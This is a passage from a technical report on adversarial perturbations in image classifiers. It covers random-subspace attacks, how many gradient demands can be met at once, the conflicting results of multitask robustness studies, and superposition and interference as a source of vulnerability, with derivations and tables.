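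Godfrey and colleagues tested the formula on a small convolutional network for MNIST and two residual networks, a ResNet9 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 for ImageNet. For each image, they drew a new random set of pixel values and ran PGD for 16 steps, changing only those values. Each subspace size had its own curve when they plotted the success rate against ε, but the curves nearly coincided when they plotted it against the combined quantity, for both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets. On MNIST, randomly oriented subspaces gave similar results to random sets of pixels.

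Their success rate includes images that the model got wrong before any perturbation, about 27% for the ResNet50. They report that success fell sharply only when V had less than about 10% of the dimensions. That figure can't be a general threshold, because by their formula a larger budget would lower it.

The exception is p = 1, where the budget limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes. The best attack on a linear score then changes only the most sensitive pixel. Since q is infinite, the exponent 1/q is zero, and the formula predicts that the dimension of V doesn't matter. On MNIST this was roughly true for large subspaces. The prediction failed for small ones, because a small random subset of pixels is less likely to include one nearly as sensitive as the best. A replacement formula based on the expected largest weight worked better for the smallest subspaces but overcorrected for larger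 ones. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the ℓ1 success rate fell at the largest budgets. A perfect search would never do worse with a larger budget, so the drop was probably due to a flaw in the attack.

In *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023) asked what share of inputs an attacker can push across a decision boundary using only perturbations from a given subspace. For a linear classifier on d-dimensional inputs, a random k-dimensional subspace and perturbations of ℓ2 length at most ε, this share is at least roughly the share of inputs within ε√(k/d) of the boundary. Suppose the inputs have 10,000 independent standard normal coordinates, and the boundary is flat and passes through the origin. A typical input then has length 100. With a random subspace of 100 dimensions (1% of the total) and perturbations of length at most 10 (a tenth of the typical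 input's length), the attacker can change the prediction on about 68% of inputs.

This helps explain why attacks that can't compute gradients still succeed by querying the model repeatedly. Dohmatob and colleagues cite one such attack, SimBA, which fooled an ImageNet classifier over 98.6% of the time while changing as few as 1,665 random coordinates out of about 150,000.

A subspace that the attacker chooses well can have far fewer dimensions than a random one. One option is to use the few directions that the gradients at many inputs share. Dohmatob and colleagues treat universal perturbations as the one-dimensional case of this. Another option is to use coarse patterns. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) described each perturbation as a sum of waves and kept only the longest ones. Keeping a fraction r of the frequencies along each axis leaves a fraction r² of the dimensions.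 Within that space, the attack still found perturbations nearly as small as unrestricted ones, though its success rate fell when r was very small.

### When the boundary curves

The lemma counts directions for a single demand on the output, and it assumes that one gradient is accurate for the whole step. If the boundary curves, the count can be too high or too low. Suppose an image with 3,072 inputs is 0.1 from the boundary and the ℓ2 budget is 0.44. These are invented cases with a boundary of three different shapes:

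| Shape of the boundary | Perpendicular directions that work |
|---|---|
| Flat | 19 |
| A sphere of radius 1, with the wrong class inside and the image outside | 5 |
| A sphere of radius 1, with the image and the correct class inside | 3,072 |

The gradient at the image and the distance to the boundary along it can be the same in all three cases. When the wrong class is inside the sphere, most directions miss it, and allowing perturbations of any size wouldn't give a sixth perpendicular direction. A step perpendicular to the gradient also leaves the sphere when the image is inside it.

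Dohmatob and colleagues had to rule out the first kind of curvature to extend their result beyond linear classifiers. If the gradient's length is at least β and the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, their guarantee holds for budgets up to αβ/L, where α is now the alignment between the subspace and the gradient. Even then, it covers only inputs within αε/2 of the boundary (by the first-order estimate), half the distance that a flat boundary would allow. They use a ball-shaped region as a counterexample to show that the limit on the budget can't be dropped in general. The results for ReLU networks cover only random or barely trained weights, but the predicted lower bounds also held in experiments on trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

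Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary without assuming that it was flat. For each image, they used an optimiser to find the shortest perturbation that changed the prediction while keeping every pixel in range. They then repeatedly searched for the next shortest perturbation at right angles to all the earlier ones. For all 100 CIFAR-10 images, they found 50 directions and then stopped searching. The search was harder on MNIST, where they found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the digits.

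I think finding 50 directions is better evidence of a curved boundary than of a flat one with many working directions. The search starts with the shortest perturbation, which lies along the gradient if the boundary is flat, so later directions orthogonal to it can't reach that boundary. With ten classes, nine boundaries separate the correct class from the others, so if all nine were flat, the search could find at most nine directions (ignoring pixel limits and assuming that the optimiser converged). Finding 50 suggests that the boundary bends towards the image in many directions, which fits the mixed curvature that Paiton and colleagues measured separately.

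The later directions weren't much longer than the first. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, the ordinary network's accuracy was 1.9% along the first direction and only 10.5% along the tenth. The later directions were much less effective against the adversarially trained network, whose accuracy with a budget of 1 was 36% along the first direction and 74% along the tenth.

Paiton and colleagues also sampled random directions inside each subspace and concluded that the boundary stays close between the directions they had found. But they reported distances only where the boundary lay within the valid pixel range. For the ordinary network, this excluded up to 60% of the sampled directions in some subspaces. The boundary is therefore close in a large part of the subspace, but not necessarily all of it.

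The results were similar for a much larger network, a WideResNet-70-16, though it was also trained on CIFAR-10's small images. Salvatore and colleagues' figure of 3,060 dimensions describes a class's whole region, while these counts include only perturbations close to one image.

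## What changes when many features must be wrong at once?

So far, a perturbation has counted as successful if it made one prediction wrong, but some attackers need to make several wrong at once. For example, a driving system might estimate what an object is, how far away it is and where its outline runs, and an attacker might want to corrupt all three estimates with a single change to the image. Requiring more errors never increases the number of perturbations that work, but it can leave nearly as many or none at all, depending largely on the angles between the gradients.

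The next three parts give this report's own derivation, which extends the lemma of Tramèr and colleagues from one requirement to several under the same linear assumption.

### Any of the demands, or all of them

Take n features or predictions, and suppose that number i becomes wrong once some score, such as its loss, has risen by γ. To first order, a perturbation δ raises that score by gᵢ·δ, where gᵢ is the score's gradient with respect to the input. The n demands are then

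gᵢ·δ ≥ γ for i = 1, …, n

The perturbations that cause one particular error fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. If any one of n errors is enough, the successful perturbations form the union of the n half-spaces, so allowing another error can only enlarge the set. An untargeted attack on a ten-class classifier works this way because any of the nine wrong labels counts as success. If the attacker needs all n errors at once, the successful perturbations form the intersection, which can only shrink with each added requirement.

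In the four-pixel example, the step had to cause two errors, one in the left/right label and one in the day/night label. Their gradients, (6, 4, −4, −6) and (1, 1, 1, 1), happen to be perpendicular. In ℓ2, the first error alone takes a step of about 0.157, and the second alone takes a step of 0.1. Causing both takes √(0.157² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.186, because perpendicular steps combine like the sides of a right triangle. If the gradients for n errors are all perpendicular to each other, and the errors would take steps of length d₁, …, dₙ on their own, the shortest step that causes them all has length √(d₁² + … + dₙ²). The errors that are hardest to cause account for most of this length, and very easy ones add almost nothing.

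### Perpendicular gradients: the cost grows as √n

Suppose all n gradients have length G and are at right angles to each other. Meeting one demand alone requires a step of length γ/G.

1. A step δ that meets every demand has a component of at least γ/G along each gradient. By Pythagoras's theorem, ‖δ‖² ≥ n(γ/G)², so the step is at least √n times as long as for one demand.
2. The step δ = (γ/G²)(g₁ + … + gₙ) meets every demand and has exactly this length, so the cheapest step costs √n times as much.
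3. Under a budget ε, the required cosine for one demand is α = γ/(εG). Adding up the n demands gives δ·(g₁ + … + gₙ) ≥ nγ. The summed gradient has length G√n, so a perturbation of length ε that meets all the demands must have a cosine of at least √n·α with it.
4. The lemma allows at most 1/α² perpendicular directions with a cosine of at least α to a given vector. Replacing α with √n·α gives at most 1/(nα²), rounded down.
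5. This limit is attainable if there are enough dimensions. Run the lemma's construction using only the direction of the summed gradient and directions perpendicular to all the gradients. Every vector in that space has equal components along the n gradients, so if it meets the demands in total, it meets each of them.

Requiring all n errors at once divides the number of usable directions by n, while requiring only one can multiply it by n. This is because each gradient can have its own set of 1/α² directions in a separate part of the space, until the dimensions run out. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 inputs and α = 0.1, each set has 100 directions, so there is room for about 30 gradients.

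| Demands (n) | Cheapest step that meets all (one demand = 1) | Perpendicular directions that meet at least one | Perpendicular directions that meet all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 25 | 5 | 2,500 | 4 |
| 100 | 10 | 3,072 | 1 |
| 101 | 10.05 | 3,072 | 0 |

With α = 0.1, the largest allowed perturbation is ten times the smallest step that meets one requirement. Meeting 100 perpendicular requirements takes all of that distance, so 101 can't all be met.

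As the number of demands grows, the share of random directions that succeed falls much faster than the number of perpendicular directions that do. For one demand, the share was about 1.5 in 100 million. A random direction's components along ten perpendicular gradients are almost independent, so the share that meets all ten demands is roughly that figure to the tenth power, or below 10⁻⁷⁵. An attacker who tries random directions will in practice never find one that works, even though an attacker who can compute the gradients still has ten perpendicular directions to choose from.

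### Related gradients

Features are rarely unrelated, so let every pair of gradients have the same cosine, ρ. The squared length of the summed gradient is now G²n(1 + (n − 1)ρ), since each of the n(n − 1) dot products between different gradients contributes ρG². The rest of the argument goes through with the new length, and the cheapest step that meets all the demands becomes

√( n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

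times as long as for one demand. The number of perpendicular directions becomes (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/(nα²), rounded down. Here are the results for 25 demands, again with α = 0.1.

| Cosine between each pair of gradients (ρ) | Cheapest step that meets all 25 (one demand = 1) | Perpendicular directions that meet all 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 52 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 13 |
| 0 | 5 | 4 |
| −0.03 | 9.4 | 1 |
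| −0.04 | 25 | 0 |

Making all 25 features wrong takes a step 1.4 times as long as making one wrong when ρ = 0.5, and 25 times as long when ρ = −0.04, which is well beyond the budget. Every row has the same number of features, so that number alone doesn't determine how much the set of working perturbations narrows.

With any positive ρ, there is also a limit to how much the perturbation must grow. However many demands there are, the factor stays below 1/√ρ, which is 1.41 for ρ = 0.5 and 10 for ρ = 0.01. A shared cosine of 0.01 would therefore keep even 3,072 demands, the most the input space can hold, within this budget. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of larger magnitude, 0.018, but random cosines are as often negative as positive and mostly cancel, whereas small cosines add up when every pair has the same sign.

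The squared length of a sum can't be negative, so the average cosine ρ can't go below −1/(n − 1), which is about −0.042 for 25 gradients. At that value the gradients add up to zero, and no step of any length makes all the required changes. Many gradients can't all strongly oppose each other, but one directly opposed pair is enough to defeat the attacker. If 24 gradients are identical and the 25th points the opposite way, the average cosine is 0.84, yet any step that makes the first 24 changes moves the last score in the wrong direction. The average cosine therefore gives only a lower limit on the step length needed, and the true length can be far greater when the cosines are unequal.

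### Features that depend on a product

So far, this report has added the steps for different features together, which is correct only if the network responds linearly. A simple counterexample is a feature that equals the product of two inputs, x₁·x₂. Suppose both inputs are 1 and the prediction is wrong when the product is negative. Changing either input to −1 makes the product −1 and the prediction wrong, but changing both returns the product to 1, and the prediction is correct again.

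Each change lowers the product by 2, so a linear forecast for the pair would be a fall of 4. The forecast leaves out the second-order term. For two steps a and b, and a function f that is at most quadratic,

f(x + a + b) − f(x) = [f(x + a) − f(x)] + [f(x + b) − f(x)] + aᵀHb

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The last term is the interaction between the steps. For the product, with a = (−2, 0) and b = (0, −2), it is (−2) × (−2) = 4, which cancels the other two terms.

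If an attacker finds one step for each of n features and adds the steps together, the change in every feature includes n(n − 1)/2 interaction terms, one for each pair of steps, which can help or hurt the attack. Halving all the steps halves their direct effects but quarters the interactions, so adding steps is safe if they are small enough. The steps needed to carry an input across a boundary may be too large.

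Following the gradient can also fail when there is only one product feature. At (1, 1) the gradient of x₁·x₂ is (1, 1), so a step against it lowers both inputs equally. After each has fallen by t, the product is (1 − t)², which is never negative, however large t is. Lowering only one input by slightly more than 1 does make the product negative.

Tramèr and colleagues built a product feature into real images. They trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, and gradient perturbations made on one fooled the other more than 60% of the time. They then altered two centre pixels in every image, giving them opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. Neither pixel means anything alone, so the linear classifier ignored them, but their product predicts the label perfectly and the quadratic classifier relied on it. An ordinary gradient perturbation now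 fooled only the linear classifier, and a change of sign at the centre fooled only the quadratic one. (The paper describes flipping both pixels, but that would leave the product unchanged, so the attack has to flip one.)

An attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both classifiers at once. This works here because each classifier hardly responds to the perturbation that fools the other. Combining perturbations would fail on two steps that act on the same product.

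It is less clear how strong such interactions are in ordinary networks. A ReLU network's second derivatives are zero except at the borders between its linear regions, so its interactions come from crossing those borders. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a digit classifier with a smooth function to obtain second derivatives, and found them to be small. This suggests that interactions are weak close to the original digit, but they could be stronger farther away.

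### Does training on more tasks help?

Multitask networks can be used to test the argument. Such a network passes an image through one shared set of layers, the backbone, and then through a separate output branch for each task. The tasks might include segmentation (labelling each pixel by object type), depth estimation, edge detection, and estimating which way surfaces face. An attacker can target one task or all of them.

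In 2020, Mao, Gupta and colleagues, in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, derived a formula close to the one above. They considered an attacker who maximises the average loss over M tasks under an ℓ2 budget. If the task gradients have similar sizes, average to zero and have the same correlation ρ in every pair, the largest rise in the average loss is proportional to

√( (1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M )

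This is the reciprocal of the factor by which the perturbation must grow to meet n demands at once. The two are reciprocals because, when every pair of task gradients has the same cosine, a step along the summed gradient raises every task's loss by the same amount.

Without that symmetry, the average loss may rise because one task fails badly while the rest are unharmed, so the formula limits the average damage without showing whether every task fails. It also doesn't imply that any single task is protected, because an attacker who wants only the depth estimate to be wrong can follow the depth gradient and ignore the others. If training on more tasks makes one task harder to attack, the training must have changed that task's own gradient or margin, which neither derivation covers.

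Mao and colleagues first tested attacks on several outputs at once, using a trained segmentation network for street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset and treating each output pixel as a task. As they included more randomly chosen pixels in the joint loss, its gradient shrank and accuracy under attack rose, quickly at first and then more slowly. They attributed the slowdown to correlation between nearby pixels, and the formula also levels off when ρ is positive.

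They then trained networks on one, two or three Cityscapes tasks and attacked all of each network's tasks at once. The attack raised the average depth error by 4.99 when depth was the only task, by 4.30 when the network also did segmentation, and by 3.85 when it also reconstructed the image. The last two increases are 86% and 77% of the first. For uncorrelated tasks with equal gradients, the formula gives 71% and 58%.

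Segmentation gained nothing by the same measure. Its score, the overlap between predicted and true regions on a scale of 0 to 100, fell under attack by 29.0 points when it was the only task, by 30.5 with depth added, and by 29.5 with all three tasks. Mao and colleagues count this as a small gain because the score under attack rose from 15.75 to 16.36, but the score without an attack was higher too. If the attack had sacrificed some success on segmentation for success on depth, these drops should have been smaller. More likely, segmentation dominated the summed gradient and the attack mostly followed segmentation's gradient.

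They also attacked single tasks, using Taskonomy, a set of indoor scenes labeled for many tasks. They paired each of 11 main tasks with each of the other ten and trained a network on each pair. Under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, 90 of the 110 two-task networks did better on the main task than a network trained on that task alone, with an average relative improvement of 10.23%. Adding segmentation reduced the error of one depth task by 59%, while adding a shading task increased the error of another by 17%.

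Part of that success comes from selection. Mao and colleagues trained each pair with two different weights on the added task and kept the network that did better under attack. If the added task had no effect and results varied only by chance, the better of two networks would still beat a third network in about two-thirds of cases, or 73 of 110. The observed number was 90, so selection probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

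The improvements are also too small to be a real defence. On Cityscapes, 100 steps of PGD against segmentation reduced the single-task network's score from 48.58 to 10.15. Adding the best auxiliary task raised the score under attack to 11.22.

### The challenge to the multitask result

A year later, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues repeated the work on a larger scale in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (2021), with 935 networks covering combinations of the same 11 Taskonomy tasks. They usually attacked the networks with 25 steps of PGD and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They measured vulnerability as the relative increase in a task's error, so a value of 5 means the error rose by five times its original size.

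A later paper confirmed Mao and colleagues' result for ℓ2 attacks. Under ℓ∞ attacks, extra tasks did not reliably help, whether the attacker targeted one task or all of them, and the benefit was also unreliable at every budget tested above 4/255. Mao and colleagues had used a budget of 4/255 for their 110 networks, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Larger networks did worse. With ResNet50 and ResNet152 backbones, 80% of the multitask networks were more vulnerable to an attack on one task than their single-task counterparts.

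The norm could matter because the √n factor is specific to ℓ2. Mao and colleagues proved their formula for ℓ2 but ran their attacks in ℓ∞. Suppose each of n tasks depended on its own patch of pixels. The gradients would be at right angles, and an ℓ2 attacker would need a step √n times as long to fool every task as to fool one. An ℓ∞ attack limits the change to each pixel separately, so the attacker could change every patch at once without raising that limit. This is an extreme case, because real tasks share most of their pixels.

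Another, simpler possibility is that the multitask benefit survives only against very small perturbations, whatever the norm. Ghamizi and colleagues report the same budget, 8/255, for both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. On a 256 × 256 image with three colour channels, an ℓ∞ perturbation of that size can have over 400 times the Euclidean length of an ℓ2 one, so the ℓ2 attack was far weaker.

Results for every pair are published for five of the tasks. The table compares each task's vulnerability alone with its range across the four partners. Auto-PGD is a stronger version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

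| Attacked task | PGD, trained alone | PGD, trained with a second task | Auto-PGD, trained alone | Auto-PGD, trained with a second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.82 | 0.86–0.97 | 0.89 | 0.88–0.92 |
| Depth (first measure) | 5.61 | 5.28–6.88 | 23.88 | 13.50–24.98 |
| Depth (second measure) | 6.4 | 5.93–8.31 | 20.15 | 15.08–26.00 |
| Surface direction | 10.82 | 7.43–9.48 | 19.02 | 12.99–17.76 |
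| Edges | 22.57 | 12.93–19.29 | 81.77 | 135.4–171.8 |

Ghamizi and colleagues' figures for surface direction and edges contradict their claim that no single-task network was more vulnerable than the multitask ones. A second task reduced vulnerability in 11 of the 20 pairs under PGD and in 9 of the 20 under Auto-PGD. Chance would give about the same counts, which supports their more cautious conclusion that extra tasks don't reliably help.

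The edge detection results suggest that weak attacks can be misleading. Every partner task appeared to make edge detection more robust under PGD, but much more vulnerable under the stronger Auto-PGD. When the researchers replaced equal task weights with unequal ones in training, the vulnerability of depth, paired with segmentation, fell from 5.74 to 1.25 under PGD but rose from 17.17 to 18.27 under Auto-PGD. They suspected gradient masking. Mao and colleagues also used unequal weights, and although some of their attacks ran for 100 steps, they didn't include Auto-PGD, so masking may account for part of their improvement too.

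Ghamizi and colleagues argue that the vulnerability of the tasks matters more than their number. They attacked a network trained on five tasks, adding tasks to the attack one at a time, and the joint loss rose most when they added segmentation. They also proved an upper limit on the increase from each new task, based on the sizes of the new gradient and the largest earlier one. The limit doesn't include the angles between gradients and is always positive, so it can't show that a particular task will raise the vulnerability, but the experiment supports their argument for segmentation.

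### What sharing a backbone does to the angles

If one task dominates a summed loss, an attack on the sum can fail to fool every task even when some perturbation would. In *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested attacks on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes with labels for segmentation, depth and surface direction. They found that attacking the summed loss harmed the tasks in about the same pattern as attacking segmentation alone. To keep any one task from dominating, they divided each task's gradient by that task's current loss before adding the gradients. On three separate networks, one for each task, this raised the average drop in performance under PGD from 50.5% to 73.4%.

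The average drop across the three tasks can still mislead, because depth error has no upper limit and one very bad depth estimate can outweigh a more even failure across all three. When the tasks shared their whole backbone, attacking depth alone caused an average drop of 105.7%, compared with 88.5% for the balanced attack.

Their most useful result about angles comes from varying how many layers the tasks shared. They attacked one task and divided the average damage to the other two by the damage to the attacked one. When the networks went from sharing no layers to sharing the whole backbone, this ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.46 for attacks on segmentation, from 0.17 to 0.53 for surface direction, and from 0.08 to 0.15 for depth. The ratio depends on how each task measures error, so it isn't a cosine, but it should rise if the gradients become more aligned. Sharing layers would then make it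 easier to fool all the tasks together, whereas a defender would add tasks to make that harder.

Even closely related tasks can be attacked separately. *Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks*, a 2024 paper, reports attacks that harmed one chosen task while preserving the others, including in adversarially trained networks. To leave a second task's loss unchanged, the step must be perpendicular to that task's gradient. If ρ is the cosine similarity between the two tasks' gradients, the step must be 1/√(1 − ρ²) times as long to do the same harm to the first task, which is about 15% longer for ρ = 0.5.

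Meeting two demands at once takes a step only 1.41 times as long as meeting one, if their gradients are perpendicular. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), an attack on either an object detector or a segmentation network left the other relatively unaffected, but an attack on the sum of their losses badly degraded both. Success on two tasks is therefore weak evidence that an attack would succeed on twenty.

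*DRIFT* (2026) tested larger numbers of demands on a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The model builds each movement in steps that gradually remove noise, and the attacker places a printed-style patch in the image to derail chosen steps. When the attack summed the gradients for 3, 5 or 10 steps, its success rate was 92%, 77% or 14.9%, respectively. With PCGrad, which removes from each gradient the part that opposes another, the rates rose to 100%, 100% and 30.9%.

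PCGrad changes how the attack searches for patches but doesn't change which patches work. Where an attack failed without PCGrad and succeeded with it, the original search had missed a working patch, so a low success rate against many demands doesn't prove that few perturbations meet them. The success rate at ten steps stayed low even with PCGrad, which could mean that few patches work or that the search still misses them.

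Conflicting gradients also limit attacks on several models at once. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports severe conflicts when the models' gradients diverge widely, but too little diversity when they are closely aligned. In the derivation's terms, a model whose gradient nearly matches another's adds almost no new requirement, while one whose gradient opposes it can make the requirements impossible to meet together.

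## Why do many features move together under one perturbation?

The angles between gradients largely determine how large a perturbation must be to make several features wrong at once, and the size of a layer limits those angles. A layer with d dimensions can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If it represents more than d features (superposition), some of their directions must overlap, so a step that changes the readout of one feature also changes the readouts of others (interference).

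Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can give features overlapping directions when each feature is usually zero. They trained the networks to compress five features into two hidden units and then rebuild them. When every feature was active in every input, the network represented the two most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero in 80% of inputs, the network represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Overlap does little harm on such sparse inputs because overlapping features are seldom active together.

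The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a layer grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues point out that ordinary networks need more directions than they have dimensions. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, computes 1,000 ImageNet logits from 512 dimensions, and the language model Llama 3 8B scores over 128,000 possible next tokens from 4,096 dimensions.

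### Small overlaps that add up

To read feature j from the activation vector h = Σ aᵢvᵢ, take the dot product of h with the feature's direction. If all the directions have length 1, the result is

v_j·h = a_j + Σ aᵢ(v_j·vᵢ), summing over every i other than j

The first term is the feature's own activation and the sum is the interference. In a hypothetical layer with 400 dimensions and 1,001 features, suppose feature j has a cosine of either 0.05 or −0.05 with each of the others. (Random directions in 400 dimensions typically overlap by about this much.) An ordinary input might activate ten of the others at strength 1. Their contributions partly cancel because they have mixed signs, leaving interference of around 0.16. The network can remove this by subtracting a threshold, such as 0.3, and applying a ReLU.

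An attacker can instead change all 1,000 other activations by 0.02, each in the direction that raises the readout of feature j. The interference is then 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1, so feature j looks fully active. The change has an ℓ2 length of 0.02 × √1000 ≈ 0.63, less than the length of 1 needed to raise a_j by 1. The linear account uses the same arithmetic, with pixels in place of features. The example assumes that the attacker can set each activation freely, which the earlier layers of a real network may not allow.

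In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the inputs are the features, so an attacker can change the features directly. Each attack could change the input by at most 10% of the average input length, measured in the ℓ2 norm. Gradient descent worked poorly on very sparse inputs because the ReLUs output zero 99% of the time, which masked the gradient, so they calculated the best attack on each feature and used whichever did the most damage. Vulnerability to these attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

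More training data wouldn't remove this weakness, because superposition can be the best solution for sparse inputs even with unlimited data. But the experiment controlled superposition by changing how sparse the inputs were, so the data changed along with the geometry. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

### The best perturbation from one class to another

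Stevinson and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 after a 2025 version under another title, used interference to predict the perturbation itself. Their toy classifier has two linear layers. An encoder matrix W_e turns the input x into a smaller activation vector h = W_e x, and the logit for class c is w_c·h. Proposition 1 gives the perturbation of ℓ2 length at most ε that most increases the logit of class k relative to that of class j:

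δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

The proof takes three steps.

1. The difference between the two logits is (w_k − w_j)·h. A perturbation δ changes h by W_e δ, so it changes the difference by (w_k − w_j)·W_e δ.
2. Moving the matrix to the other side of the dot product turns this into g·δ, where g = W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j).
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g·δ is at most ‖g‖ε, and δ = εg/‖g‖ reaches that limit.

Each input coordinate i has a direction vᵢ in the hidden layer, given by column i of W_e. By the formula, the attack changes coordinate i in proportion to vᵢ·(w_k − w_j). In the trained toy networks, evidence for a class entered the layer along nearly the same direction used to read it out. When the class directions overlap, the attack therefore also changes inputs for classes other than j and k. If all the directions were perpendicular, the product would be zero for those classes.

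The proof does not depend on superposition. The vector g is the gradient of the margin, and a step along the gradient is the best ℓ2 step for any linear network. The proposition is useful because it expresses the gradient in terms of the feature directions, so we can predict from their overlaps which unrelated inputs an attack will change.

### Five classes in a plane

The five corners of the pentagon represent five classes, numbered 0 to 4, with directions 72° apart. Each class has one input giving the evidence for it, and the true class is the one with the most evidence. The network encodes and decodes each class along the same unit vector. The vectors for neighbouring classes have a dot product of cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and those for classes two places apart have a dot product of cos 144° ≈ −0.81.

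For an attack from class 0 to class 1, each input changes in proportion to vᵢ·(v₁ − v₀). For class 2 this is 0.31 − (−0.81) = 1.12. For classes 0 to 4 in order, the changes are proportional to −0.69, 0.69, 1.12, 0 and −1.12, so the inputs for classes 2 and 4 change the most, even though the attack is between classes 0 and 1. Here is the attack on x = (0.6, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) with a step of length 0.04.

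| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change | −0.015 | +0.015 | +0.024 | 0 | −0.024 |
| Evidence after | 0.585 | 0.515 | 0.024 | 0 | −0.024 |
| Logit before | 0.755 | 0.685 | −0.331 | −0.890 | −0.219 |
| Logit after | 0.717 | 0.723 | −0.271 | −0.890 | −0.279 |

The prediction switches to class 1, although class 0 still has clearly more evidence. The attack makes one input slightly negative. If inputs had to stay at zero or above, the step would need a length of about 0.047. An attacker could even switch the prediction by changing only the inputs for classes 2 and 4, with a step of length about 0.044.

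If the layer had five dimensions and five perpendicular directions, the attack would change only the first two inputs. The prediction would switch when both equalled 0.55, after a step of 0.071, but the true class would change at the same point, so no perturbation of any size would be adversarial.

In Tanay and Griffin's terms, interference has tilted the boundary. The boundary between the true classes depends only on the first two inputs, and the network's boundary is tilted 58° from it. Ordinary inputs rarely reveal the tilt because the evidence for classes 2 and 4 is usually zero.

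Four of the five logits in the table move. The class 2 logit rises more than the class 1 logit, but it started too low for the prediction to change to class 2. A step of about 1.8 in the same direction would have raised it past the class 1 logit. Moving many features is therefore easier than making many predictions wrong. The five directions add up to zero, so no step can raise all five logits together. This is the extreme case of conflicting demands in the cost formula.

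### What the toy experiments found

Stevinson and colleagues compared the predicted direction with the perturbations that PGD found under an ℓ2 budget of 0.2. The average cosine similarity between them was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Adding biases and a ReLU to the output barely changed the averages in the two larger cases. Random directions had an average cosine similarity of zero with the predicted direction.

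This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks. PGD follows the gradient, and in a linear network the prediction is the gradient of the margin, so the two should agree whether or not the features overlap. Comparing against random directions is also too easy a test, since any perturbation that fools the network must have some minimum cosine with the gradient. A better test is an attack that doesn't use gradients, such as Square Attack. With 90 classes and a budget of 0.1, its perturbations had an average cosine of 0.55 with the prediction.

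The experiments that varied the amount of superposition are more convincing. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attack attempts produced no adversarial examples at any budget tested. The next table shows the share of inputs the network still classified correctly under attack as more classes shared each dimension.

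| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack, two hidden dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Accuracy under attack, five hidden dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

With one class per dimension, accuracy is below 100% even though the uncompressed networks had no adversarial examples. These results are consistent if the remaining errors were inputs the network already got wrong without an attack, or inputs whose true class changed under attack. Moving right along a row also adds classes, which could itself make the task harder. That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy was much higher with ten classes in five dimensions (87.2%) than with six classes in two (31.0%). An independent replication in 2026 found the same downward trend.

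In another experiment, the researchers forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's inputs alone, as Proposition 1 predicts. The arrangement of the directions matters as well as the number of dimensions. Put class 1 at (1, 0) and class 2 at (0, 1) in a plane. If class 3 lies halfway between them, an attack from class 1 to class 2 doesn't touch its input. If class 3 lies at (1, −1)/√2 instead, its input changes more than either of theirs. (The toy study also measured transfer between models, which ranged from 5% to 98% depending on how similar their arrangements were.)

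These results establish that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples. Every input in the toy task is real evidence for its own class, so the network has no misleading pattern to learn, and its vulnerability comes from compression alone.

Superposition isn't necessary for adversarial vulnerability, though. The four-pixel classifier's two features fit at right angles in a two-unit layer, and a small perturbation still fools it. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient, and they suggest that it may be the main cause where capacity is tight and a secondary one elsewhere.

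### Interference in image classifiers

To test the idea on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They inserted a layer of two to ten dimensions just before the output. The fewer dimensions this layer has, the more the class directions must overlap.

The experiment compared two profiles for each successful attack. The first estimated how far the perturbation pushed each class's logit, using the pixel gradients. The second predicted the same pushes from the output weights alone, as w_c·(w_t − w_s) for an attack from source class s to target class t. The comparison excluded the source and target classes, since any successful attack must move those two apart. In one example, a perturbation that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the logit for "horse" and raised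 the one for "ship".

| Dimensions before the output | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two profiles | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Average absolute cosine between two class directions | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Accuracy without an attack | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy under PGD (ℓ∞ budget 2/255) | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

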